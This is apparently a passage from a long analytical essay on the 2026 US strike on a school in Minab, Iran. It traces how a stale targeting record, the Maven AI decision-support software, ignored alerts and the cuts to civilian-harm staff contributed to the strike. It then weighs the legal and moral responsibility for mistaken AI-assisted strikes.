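The building was originally part of a base of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Between 2013 and 2016, workers fenced it off, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had also had an online presence for years, so anyone could have identified it online.

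The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied Central Command's target data, still listed the building as military. According to a New York Times report of 11 March, recounted in Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a preliminary US inquiry found that Central Command officers used this outdated data to create the coordinates. Whoever maintained the agency's record could have prevented the strike years earlier by changing one entry. There is no public evidence that these people knew about the school, and they may have had no reason to look at a quiet compound.

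According to officials cited by Bloomberg, at least one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Aydogan relays a slightly different version from CNN, in which a surveillance tool detected the changes and the finding never reached the main database or the decision-makers. Both versions may describe the same note.

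The analyst could not have stopped a strike that nobody would plan for another seven years, and may have assumed that the note would reach whoever needed it. The data was wrong, but the organisation had also failed to make anyone responsible for carrying corrections between its two systems. The Pentagon was already replacing its old targeting database, MIDB, with an AI-powered successor called MARS. Straight Arrow News reports that the older intelligence came from these two databases. An old error can persist in a newer database unless a person or program checks the entry against what is actually there.

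### Warnings that commanders set aside

The software the Pentagon uses to develop targets had alerts for records that needed re-verification. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had not managed to update every record. They reportedly refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites for later. This order makes some sense because a missile launcher can move within the hour, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct, as with the workshop that had become a clinic. Analysts who worry mainly about targets moving will tend to miss this kind of mistake.

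The commanders knew, or should have known, that some records were old. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. No public account shows that any commander knew there was a school on the site. An alert about a record's age also does little to show which old records are dangerous, especially if hundreds of targets have one. Still, if CNN's sources are right, this was a failure of command, because the commanders had a warning in front of them and the authority to remove a target or wait for a new picture.

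Checking might not have taken long. If 500 of 1,000 targets had alerts and an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each of their records with a recent image, the job would have taken 125 hours, or a little over six hours for 20 analysts. Proper re-vetting takes longer than that comparison, but in this case a recent image would have shown the playground.

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed the rush to the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming air assault in the final days of February. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That is a serious reason to attack many sites at once, but a weak reason to include every site on the first day. Central Command could have left a fixed building with an old record off the list, asked an analyst to look at it, and struck it two days later if it was a naval facility. The law requires attackers to do everything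 feasible to verify a target, and the United States could have allowed more time for this because it chose when to start.

### What staff expected from Maven

No one had corrected the site's classification when it went into Maven. Central Command gave the Revolutionary Guard's navy high priority because it can disrupt traffic in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such a list, which includes assessing how each target fits the operation's aims. Before this attack, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the investigation.

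Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, though the Los Angeles Times account says it is not clear why. Staff who expect such warnings could take the absence of one as evidence that a record is current. Suppose one record in ten is out of date, and staff believe that the software catches 80% of those without ever flagging a good one. An unflagged record then seems to have about a 2% chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for this at all, the chance is still 10%.

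A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. That could explain the misunderstanding, but it doesn't excuse the command from finding out what its main targeting software checked. Palantir employees, including former senior military officials, worked at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so an officer could have asked them.

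After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. The update suggests that the check some staff had relied on was technically possible, but it doesn't establish that Palantir had promised it earlier. Nobody has said how many errors the functions miss or how many false alarms they raise. They would have caught the school only with access to recent images, the 2019 note or some other sign that the site had changed.

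CNN reported that alerts were ignored, while Bloomberg reported that they were missing, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The alerts may have stayed in the target-development software and never appeared in Maven, in which case people reviewing the list could have thought nothing on it had been flagged. Or the alerts may have been visible throughout, and the commanders who overrode them may not have been the people who trusted Maven. The first would be partly a failure of software design, while the second would be mostly a failure of command and training.

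### The same strike without AI

In March, officials thought it unlikely that an AI-assisted system had caused the mistake. By September, the officials involved in the investigation blamed an over-reliance on AI, along with the old intelligence, the rush and the staffing cuts. Both statements can be true, because relying on a program can lead people to stop looking for an error that the program didn't create. Just Security's analysis raises the possibility that software gave a ten-year-old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

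The stale record could have led to the same strike without any AI. An officer working from a printed list would have found the same entry, and the naval force would have been a priority anyway. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

AI most likely contributed by speeding up targeting. CSIS thinks a list roughly a tenth as long was possible before Maven. With a list that short, the Minab site might have dropped off, or an analyst might have had time to open a recent image. The site might also have stayed on the list and gone unchecked. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Maven's algorithms moved the site up the list or merely sorted it by criteria that officers had set, or whether the screen showed the age of the record, and choosing between these possibilities would require knowing both.

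An automatic comparison of old and new satellite images might also have prevented the strike, since the changes in Minab were large. The software could have reported that the compound looked different from 2013 even if it could not recognise a school, but a person would still have had to read the report.

### The reviewers who remained

After Maven, the site still had to pass Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and approving commanders. According to a Just Security analysis, they and the Defense Intelligence Agency shared responsibility for verification. But the lawyers, like the staff estimating civilian harm, would have been working from a file that described a naval facility. The analysis therefore treats the legal review as a systemic failure rather than one lawyer's mistake.

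The ship's crew was even less able to catch the mistake. They fired the Tomahawks from far away, so no pilot flew over the target who might have seen children in the yard. The last person who could realistically have caught the mistake was probably someone ashore, by asking how old the information was.

Until the previous year, a specific team had been responsible for asking about civilians near a target. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up a civilian-harm programme with about 200 people, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Early in 2025, Hegseth polled the top commanders about cutting it. The options included cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small central office, and eliminating the programme, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Every commander opposed the idea,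 as Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that fewer than 20 staff remained across several teams, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years. They included mapping where civilians lived and worked, assessing who might be present, and finding ways to attack with less risk.

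The officials said the review was missing because the team lacked staff and because of a decision not to involve it in planning and operations. More staff would not have helped if the team was still left out. Even with its old staff of ten, the team would have had a heavy load, with 1,000 targets to review, or 100 each. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake, but the team seems to have had a good chance, because mapping civilian buildings near a base would have meant looking at the same images and public information that identified the school.

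### The inspector general and the missing posts

The Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of the programme on 13 May 2026, according to Crow and Warren in a letter from lawmakers to Hegseth. ProPublica reported that the inspector general described the department's civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive". Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* finds that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and the federal laws that require it to reduce civilian casualties. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict drew the same conclusion in The Intercept (2026).

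The inspector general evaluated the programme as a whole, so the evaluation does not establish that the cuts caused the deaths in Minab. The anonymous officials in the separate investigation drew that link, but they called the missing review a gap and did not claim it was decisive.

Central Command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. In August, Rose and Allam reported that the Pentagon might restore part of the wider programme, but it does not appear to have announced any restoration since. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some foreign allies. Adding staff may not change much by itself. Wes Bryant, the center's chief of civilian harm assessments until the cuts, told The Intercept in July that what was left had little or no influence on operations, and that the department kept it mainly so it could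 say it was following the law.

### The UN mission's findings

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day as the Minab attack, which US Central Command denies carrying out. The mission is a panel of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, and its findings are not legally binding.

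The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door, according to AP's account in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes this as the United States intentionally targeting a school building. That wording is easy to misread, because the people who chose the building may not have known it was a school, even though the missiles hit where they were aimed.

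The mission found that the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and so had acted recklessly, a legal standard that demands more than negligence. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the alerts support this finding to some extent, since a commander who overrides a warning about old records knows there is some risk. Whether a particular commander knew the risk was substantial depends on how often old records had turned out to be wrong, and on what that commander saw.

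According to the Reuters account of the UN report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. Both this intelligence and the stale record could have played a part. Staff whose database listed the building as military would have found the intelligence more believable, and the commander's reported presence might explain why nobody wanted to wait. But whoever received the intelligence could also have asked which building he was in and what else went on there.

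The mission had no access to Iran. Its chair, Sara Hossain, said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that the report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, photographs, experts and documents from the Iranian government. Much of the report concerns Iran's killing of protesters. The evidence about the building is strong because the images are clear and the mission found no sign of military use, but the evidence about what American commanders were thinking is less direct.

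The White House answered that Iran's government was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because of what it called the council's anti-American and antisemitic bias. Neither reply explained how the building got onto the target list. President Trump had at first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and on 14 July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. A source close to the White House, however, blamed "bad intel; old maps" in comments to NewsNation, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*.

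### An unpublished report

The full Pentagon investigation began in March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered it, although his own command had carried out the strike. Investigators interviewed service members who were involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May, and by September officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months.

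In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The elections were held on 3 November, and as of 22 November the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic.

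The military has not publicly disciplined anyone for the strike. The nearest thing to a sanction was a set of impeachment articles against Hegseth, which Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced on 9 November. One of them concerned the dismantled civilian protections. The House voted 211 to 204 the next day to send the articles to a committee, according to *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* in the Tehran Times, an Iranian outlet with an obvious interest in the story.

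Congress could still force the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days, but the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared its investigation complete. The Senate's draft has a similar requirement. In October, negotiators were still working on a joint text.

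## Who is legally answerable when the target was misidentified?

The state is answerable if its forces broke the law, but often no individual is guilty of a crime. An honest mistake about what a building was normally defeats a war crimes charge, and a superior is not liable for a crime that no subordinate committed. That leaves military discipline. After American forces destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the discipline consisted of reprimands, retraining and removal from command.

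| Kind of liability | Who answers | What someone has to establish | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces or agents carried out the act, and the act broke an international obligation | Reparation, including compensation |
| Criminal guilt | The person on trial | The forbidden conduct and the required state of mind; for some crimes, also that the conduct caused death or injury | Usually prison |
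| Command responsibility | A military superior | Subordinates under the superior's effective control committed a crime; the superior knew or should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it | Usually prison |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A breach of orders or duty | From counselling to a court-martial |

### When a state answers for a mistake

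A state answers for what its armed forces do and can't escape responsibility by blaming the software they used. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* bases this responsibility on the commander's ultimate responsibility for authorising a weapon's use in accordance with the law.

It is less clear whether every mistaken attack breaks the law. On a strict view, a state that bombs a clinic has attacked a civilian object and owes reparation, whatever its officers believed. Military lawyers more often hold that the state has not broken the law if the attackers made all feasible checks and a reasonable commander could have made the same mistake. According to the article on distinction, any difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from this unsettled law on mistakes, not from AI.

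The international lawyer Marko Milanovic discussed such mistakes of fact in a series of blog posts in 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. An important question is whether an honest belief is enough or must also be reasonable. The answer varies between branches of international law, and *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022) calls their treatment of the subject fragmented.

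Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports Milanovic's argument that the military could probably have identified the school, since journalists did so from open sources alone. If the check was that easy, the mistake was hardly reasonable, and the United States would be in breach on either view of the law.

A state that breaks the law of war owes full reparation and must prosecute any war crimes by its forces, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* The United States usually makes *ex gratia* payments instead, without admitting wrongdoing.

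### Honest mistakes and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. *Mistake of Fact in International Law* (Pereverzeva, 2020) quotes Article 32 of the statute, under which a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it negates the mental element of the crime. An officer who mistakes a clinic for a drone workshop intends to attack a workshop, so the mistake negates that element.

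A factual mistake can rule out intent even if it is unreasonable, although judges may not believe an officer who claims to have missed something obvious. But an officer who knows a building is a clinic, and wrongly thinks that treating wounded soldiers makes it a lawful target, still intends to attack a clinic, because that mistake is about the law.

Some courts also punish recklessness, where an officer knows there is a serious risk that the building is civilian and attacks without good reason to take that risk. This differs from negligence, where the officer should have noticed the risk but didn't.

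The ICC probably requires more than recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. Its judges required direct intent in the Katanga case in 2008, according to Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its Galić judgment that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", the word used in Additional Protocol I. William Fenrick, a former prosecutor there, said this took "a high degree of recklessness". The Protocol's offence also requires death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute punishes the attack itself, according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022).

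In American military law, "willfully" generally means deliberately, so recklessness would not qualify. Kumar explains that the US military code lists no specific war crimes and that prosecutors normally charge soldiers with ordinary offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Even Cox, who is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, thinks those offences are poorly suited to targeting cases.

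Article 92 of the code, which covers neglect of duty, may be more useful. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), calls it a more realistic way than the Rome Statute to hold individuals accountable for Minab. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school.

Failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime. But Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, says in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that gross failures can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks it would be difficult to deny that the staff behind the Minab strike intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That claim seems too strong for staff who saw only a file describing a naval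 base. Their failure to verify the target is evidence of recklessness only if they knew that such files were often wrong.

In April 2026, more than 100 legal experts in the United States, including Schmitt, concluded that the strike probably broke the law of armed conflict and could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The UN mission later found that the United States had acted recklessly, but it was not trying any individual.

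### What followed the Kunduz strike

The Kunduz case shows what sanctions can follow when an American investigation finds breaches of the law. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma centre that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in the Afghan city, killing 42 people. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports that the crew had taken off 69 minutes early without the no-strike information, and that their satellite radio failed on the way. When they entered the target's coordinates, their system directed them to an open field. They then looked nearby for a building that matched the description and settled on the trauma centre, about 400 metres from the real target.

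The investigators found that American forces had broken the rules of engagement and the law on precautions, distinction and proportionality. According to Just Security, a sensor operator on the aircraft had raised doubts about the target, and the crew could see nine unarmed people sitting and walking around. The aircraft fired 211 rounds. According to the report, each commander had "a duty to know, and available resources to know" that the compound was protected.

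The press office of US Central Command reported that 16 service members, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary action (CENTCOM, 2016). General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, dealt with 12 of the 16 himself. The measures included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining.

Campbell referred five people who had returned to the United States, including the officer he had removed from command, to Votel, then head of Special Operations Command. Votel issued four letters of reprimand or admonishment and ordered boards to review the flight certification of three aircrew. The fifth person received a written reprimand from another commander and had to recertify for the job. The military redacted their names.

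Nobody faced a court-martial, RFE/RL (2016) reported. Votel consulted legal advisers and concluded that the strike was neither a war crime nor a potential court-martial offence because it was unintentional, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). But someone can be guilty of neglect of duty without intending to hit a hospital. Votel also cited the intense fighting and the equipment failures, which are better reasons for leniency than for ruling out an offence.

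Just Security's main criticism is that the 120-page report never examined whether the conduct was reckless. A conviction might still have been difficult, because a court-martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The findings only had to rest on the greater weight of the evidence, according to the legal review in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). MSF's *Kunduz* states that its request for an independent inquiry had gone unanswered when the military announced its findings. The military made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the facility.

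### Bo on AI and the mental element

Software can make recklessness harder to prove, because an operator who sees only a summary may never become aware of the risk. In a 2021 article on attacks with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support, Bo considered whether consciously accepting a risk to civilians could count as intent. The Asser Institute's *New publication* summarises the conclusion that even this lower standard would fail to establish guilt in most cases where humans and machines work together, because the machine changes the conditions in which people think and decide.

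In a 2025 paper, Bo replies to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons against the objection that they leave nobody to blame. Heller points out that soldiers also make honest mistakes without committing crimes, so the gap in accountability matters only if machines make it larger. Bo answers that human and machine errors can't be separated so neatly. For example, an engineer's poor choice of label may combine with an old record and a hurried review, and the result can't be counted as either a human error or a machine error.

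Heller's point still holds for an individual operator, who has the same defence whether they trusted a bad program or a bad printed file. But Bo is right that looking only at the operator may miss the people whose choices caused the error.

Bo expects future cases to focus less on who launched an attack and more on who failed to supervise or stop it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused could have foreseen the harm, which may be impossible if nobody can explain why the program nominated the building. The Opinio Juris article on responsibility gaps adds that liability for failing to act is ostensibly limited to crimes that require a harmful result. Such a case would therefore be easier to bring under the Protocol's offence than under the Rome Statute's.

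As of May 2025, Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution over AI-enabled targeting. Bo warns that courts could blame the wrong person. Similarly, as airliners became more automated, pilots were still held responsible for accidents even though they controlled less of the flight.

### When reliance on software is reasonable

Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a strike like Minab have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. The legal researcher Natali Gbele argues in the Völkerrechtsblog article that commanders must assess the reliability of both the intelligence and the software.

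A commander can't personally test a program, so whether relying on it is reasonable depends largely on what the military did beforehand. The military should have tested the program on similar buildings in similar places and told officers how often it was wrong. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, by Leah West, similarly interprets "appropriate care" as conscious decisions about using a system in a particular context, informed by its function, the user's training and knowledge of the target.

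Good test results don't excuse an officer from making a quick check when one is available, such as opening a recent picture when the database may be years old. Bo goes further and argues that failing to configure a targeting platform to use recent data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. On that view, the state could be in breach because of a setting somebody chose long before the operator saw the target.

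### Three versions of one strike

Suppose a program nominates a building as a drone workshop. An operator reviews the nomination and recommends a strike, and the commander approves it. But the building is now a clinic, and the strike kills 12 patients and nurses.

In the first version, the operator had no sign of an error. The record was marked as current, a recent picture showed vans outside, and the program had done well in tests on such buildings. The operator is not guilty under any of the standards above, because the operator did not intend to attack a clinic and was not aware of a serious risk. Command responsibility does not apply either, since no subordinate committed a crime. But suppose the clinic had sent its coordinates to another headquarters, which never passed them on. The state would then probably be in breach, even though the operator was blameless, because its forces as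 a whole had not done everything feasible.

In the second version, the screen showed a warning that the record was eight years old, and the operator dismissed it. The ICC would probably still acquit if the operator honestly believed the building was a workshop. A court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt would consider what the operator could have learned from the warning. If it appeared on nine out of ten records and almost all of those records proved correct, dismissing it may have been careless but not reckless. If it read "possible medical facility", the operator could hardly deny knowing about the risk.

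In either case, neglect of duty would be easier to prove, provided the operator's orders required a check. If the operator left the warning out of the brief, the commander may have a good defence. If the commander also saw the warning and approved the strike anyway, the commander's own state of mind becomes the issue.

In the third version, the commander had ordered operators to spend no more than 30 seconds on each nomination, but the picture that would have revealed the clinic took 15 minutes to find. The operator followed orders and had no particular reason to suspect this building, so the operator probably committed no crime for which the commander could answer as a superior. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was personally reckless in setting the limit. It would help to have evidence that staff had warned of frequent errors or that there was no urgent reason for the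 pace. If enemy drones were already in the air, 30 seconds might have been all that was feasible.

Courts also do not seem to have settled whether a commander in the third version intends mistaken strikes that are expected but cannot be identified in advance. Suppose the commander knew that about one nomination in 20 was wrong and approved 500. The commander could be almost certain that some of the 500 were civilian buildings, without knowing which. The Rome Statute's general definition of intent includes awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that this covers the 25 or so mistaken strikes. The defence would answer that the commander meant each strike to hit a military target, and the ICC's requirement of direct intent favours the defence.

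Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) presents the Minab strike as a sign of a structural problem with fast targeting rather than an exceptional failure. *Mistakes in War* (2024), by the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, describes how everyone involved in a mistaken strike can avoid blame. In a passage that Bo quotes, the targeteer can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the targeting package.

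The Kunduz recommendations would sensibly make each headquarters bear the risk that comes with its authority to approve, instead of letting it pass that risk down to subordinate units. If they were applied here, an investigation would start with the 30-second limit and whoever set it.

### Could rejecting the machine's advice look unreasonable?

Lawyers measure a decision to attack against the judgement of a reasonable commander, and Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries about how decision-support programs affect that judgement. A program's early casualty estimate can anchor later thinking, and officers who keep following recommendations may lose the ability to decide without them.

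If most competent commanders come to follow the program's advice, an investigator might assume that a reasonable commander would follow it. Anyone who rejected the advice would then have to justify doing so. Dorsey does not discuss this possibility, but it can be tested on the workshop.

A commander who refuses a strike the program recommends does not breach the targeting rules, which restrict attacks but do not require the destruction of any particular target. The commander may still get into trouble with superiors, especially if drones from the building later kill soldiers. Striking the building after the program has marked it as a clinic would look unreasonable, and rightly so unless the commander had better evidence. Similarly, a commander can cancel a strike because the program's casualty estimate seems too low without breaking any targeting rule, but needs good reasons to attack because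 the estimate seems too high.

The law of targeting therefore gives little basis for this worry, though the risk to military careers is real. A more serious legal danger is that investigators will accept a commander's agreement with the program as proof that a strike was reasonable. A commander who approves a strike should have to explain why the evidence was good enough, whether or not the program recommended the strike.

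### The supplier and the lawyer

Software suppliers face little legal risk from international criminal courts. The ICC tries people, not companies, and an engineer who knows nothing about a strike would rarely have the state of mind needed to be guilty as an accomplice. Bo does not settle when programmers, or the officials who review new weapons, could be criminally responsible.

American law also protects military contractors from many civil claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set out when a contractor is immune from liability for a design defect. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

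Another protection comes from *Koohi v. United States* (1992), in which relatives of some of the Iran Air 655 victims sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims. The government was immune from claims over combat activities in wartime, and the court held that this also barred the claims against the manufacturers. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors share this protection.

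For a program like Maven, the *Boyle* defence would depend on who specified what the program should check and what the supplier disclosed. A supplier would have difficulty meeting the last condition if it knew that officers expected warnings about old records and that the program gave none, but kept quiet. A court might still dismiss the case because the harm arose from combat. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), by the law professor Gabor Rona, notes that regulators and courts push private companies to act responsibly. Rona therefore considers self-driving cars an imperfect comparison for military AI.

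A military lawyer who advised approval is not automatically answerable for a mistaken strike, because the commander makes the decision. A lawyer who relied on a folder describing the building as a drone workshop has the same mistake-of-fact defence as everyone else. A lawyer who knew that the building was a clinic and supplied a justification anyway could be an accomplice. That advice would not make the attack lawful or, in most cases, excuse a commander who knew the facts.

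The lawyer who saw that the record was eight years old and didn't ask about it falls between those two cases. A charge of neglect would depend on whether checking the facts was part of the lawyer's job or only the analyst's. Orenstein lists military lawyers alongside targeting officers and commanders as people who must remain accountable when a strike is approved. A military that wants its lawyers to question the age of a record should therefore put that duty in their orders.

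## Who is morally responsible for the mistake?

Usually several people share moral responsibility for a mistaken strike. Each is to blame to the extent that they could have prevented it and knew, or should have found out, that something was wrong. The people who supplied the data and chose the settings may be more to blame than the person who approved the strike, who may have known much less. Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, is responsible when everyone involved has a good excuse.

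### When blame is fair

Blame normally requires control over the act and knowledge of what one is doing. *Meaningful human command* (2023) divides control into the freedom to decide and the capacity to act as intended, so a responsible soldier needs both of these as well as awareness of the situation. An operator who recognises a clinic but whose warning reaches the aircraft too late lacks only the capacity to act as intended.

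Ignorance excuses a person only if they are not to blame for it. An analyst who never opened the recent picture in the target folder can't plead ignorance of the playground it shows. Whether someone is to blame for their ignorance depends on what they did when they could have found out. Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen, think ignorance is culpable only if the person knowingly did something wrong then. Others think it is enough that a reasonably careful person would have checked. If it never occurred to the staff who kept the old record on the Minab school that it might be wrong, they may be blameless on Rosen's view, but not on the other view.

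This is a different question from legal guilt. An officer may escape conviction because the law requires intent and still deserve blame for carelessness.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems due although no person meets the conditions for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for machines that keep learning while in use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

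1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns during operation changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has better information than they do or works too fast.
4. So for some of what it does, it would be unfair to blame anyone.

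One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns and makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have foreseen that particular wait. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and so has to find another way to deal with responsibility for them.

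Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has five steps:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we could fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if its choices reflect what it has learned since they built it.
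3. The commander is not responsible for choices that the commander did not control.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them, but not enough to bear the blame themselves. Robillard (2017) points out in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that arguments of this kind are objections to autonomous weapons in principle, whereas worries about their spread or their abuse by states depend on circumstances.

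### If a person approves each strike

With decision support, the commander controls whether the strike happens. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his problem in the short to medium term, but he thinks a version of it returns when the person relies heavily on information from a machine. His example is a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but has no control over how a computer turns radar data into moving icons that show whether an aircraft is probably a friend or an enemy.

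The claim that the commander lacks control is therefore much weaker for decision support, and the main doubt is whether the commander knew enough to be held responsible. But a commander who trusts a human analyst's report may be equally wrong and blameless. Blame depends on whether the commander had good reason to trust the source and a chance to ask questions. A commander planning a strike on a workshop may have days to decide, while Sparrow's pilot has seconds.

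Matthias also objects to relying on human approval, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if such experts were available, nobody would need the program. The same objection applies to an army that buys targeting software to approve more strikes than its staff can check. It applies less to an army that uses software to search weeks of video and then has people examine the few buildings it finds, because checking a building is much less work than finding it.

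The claim about learning also needs adjusting, because a targeting program whose settings stay fixed after training does not change its own rules in the field, and tests can establish how often it is wrong on similar targets. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will work in a given case. That is a fair point about an operator looking at one building, but knowing the error rate makes it fair to blame the person who decides to adopt the program. Whoever approved wide use of Lavender's lists, for instance, reportedly had such a figure.

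### Answering for a known risk

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies to Sparrow that the commander had control, because they chose whether to switch the weapon on. The commander could also foresee an error, knowing that a machine working by itself might make mistakes. On this view there is no gap in responsibility, and the same reasoning applies even more easily to a commander who approves each strike.

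Sparrow considered a similar reply based on artillery. Crews accept that some shells will land off target, and their commander answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow thinks it is fair to hold the commander responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable, but unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. Decision support fits the artillery comparison better, because a person makes the final choice.

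But foreseeing a risk does not make someone blameworthy for taking it. Anyone who drives to work can foresee a fatal accident, but we blame only drivers who were careless or should not have been driving. A commander who used a well-tested program, allowed time for checks and had a good reason to strike may owe the victims' families an explanation without being at fault. The start-button argument identifies someone who should answer questions about the strike, but it does not establish that this person is to blame.

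The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people should accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, including what they could not predict. They call this a moral gambit, and it applies to the weapon's designers and developers as well as the officers who deploy it. Each must understand the risks and agree freely, so a superior can't order anyone to accept responsibility, and it can't simply come with a rank. Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons with a non-lethal purpose, arguing that with lethal weapons it would be a gamble with other people's lives.

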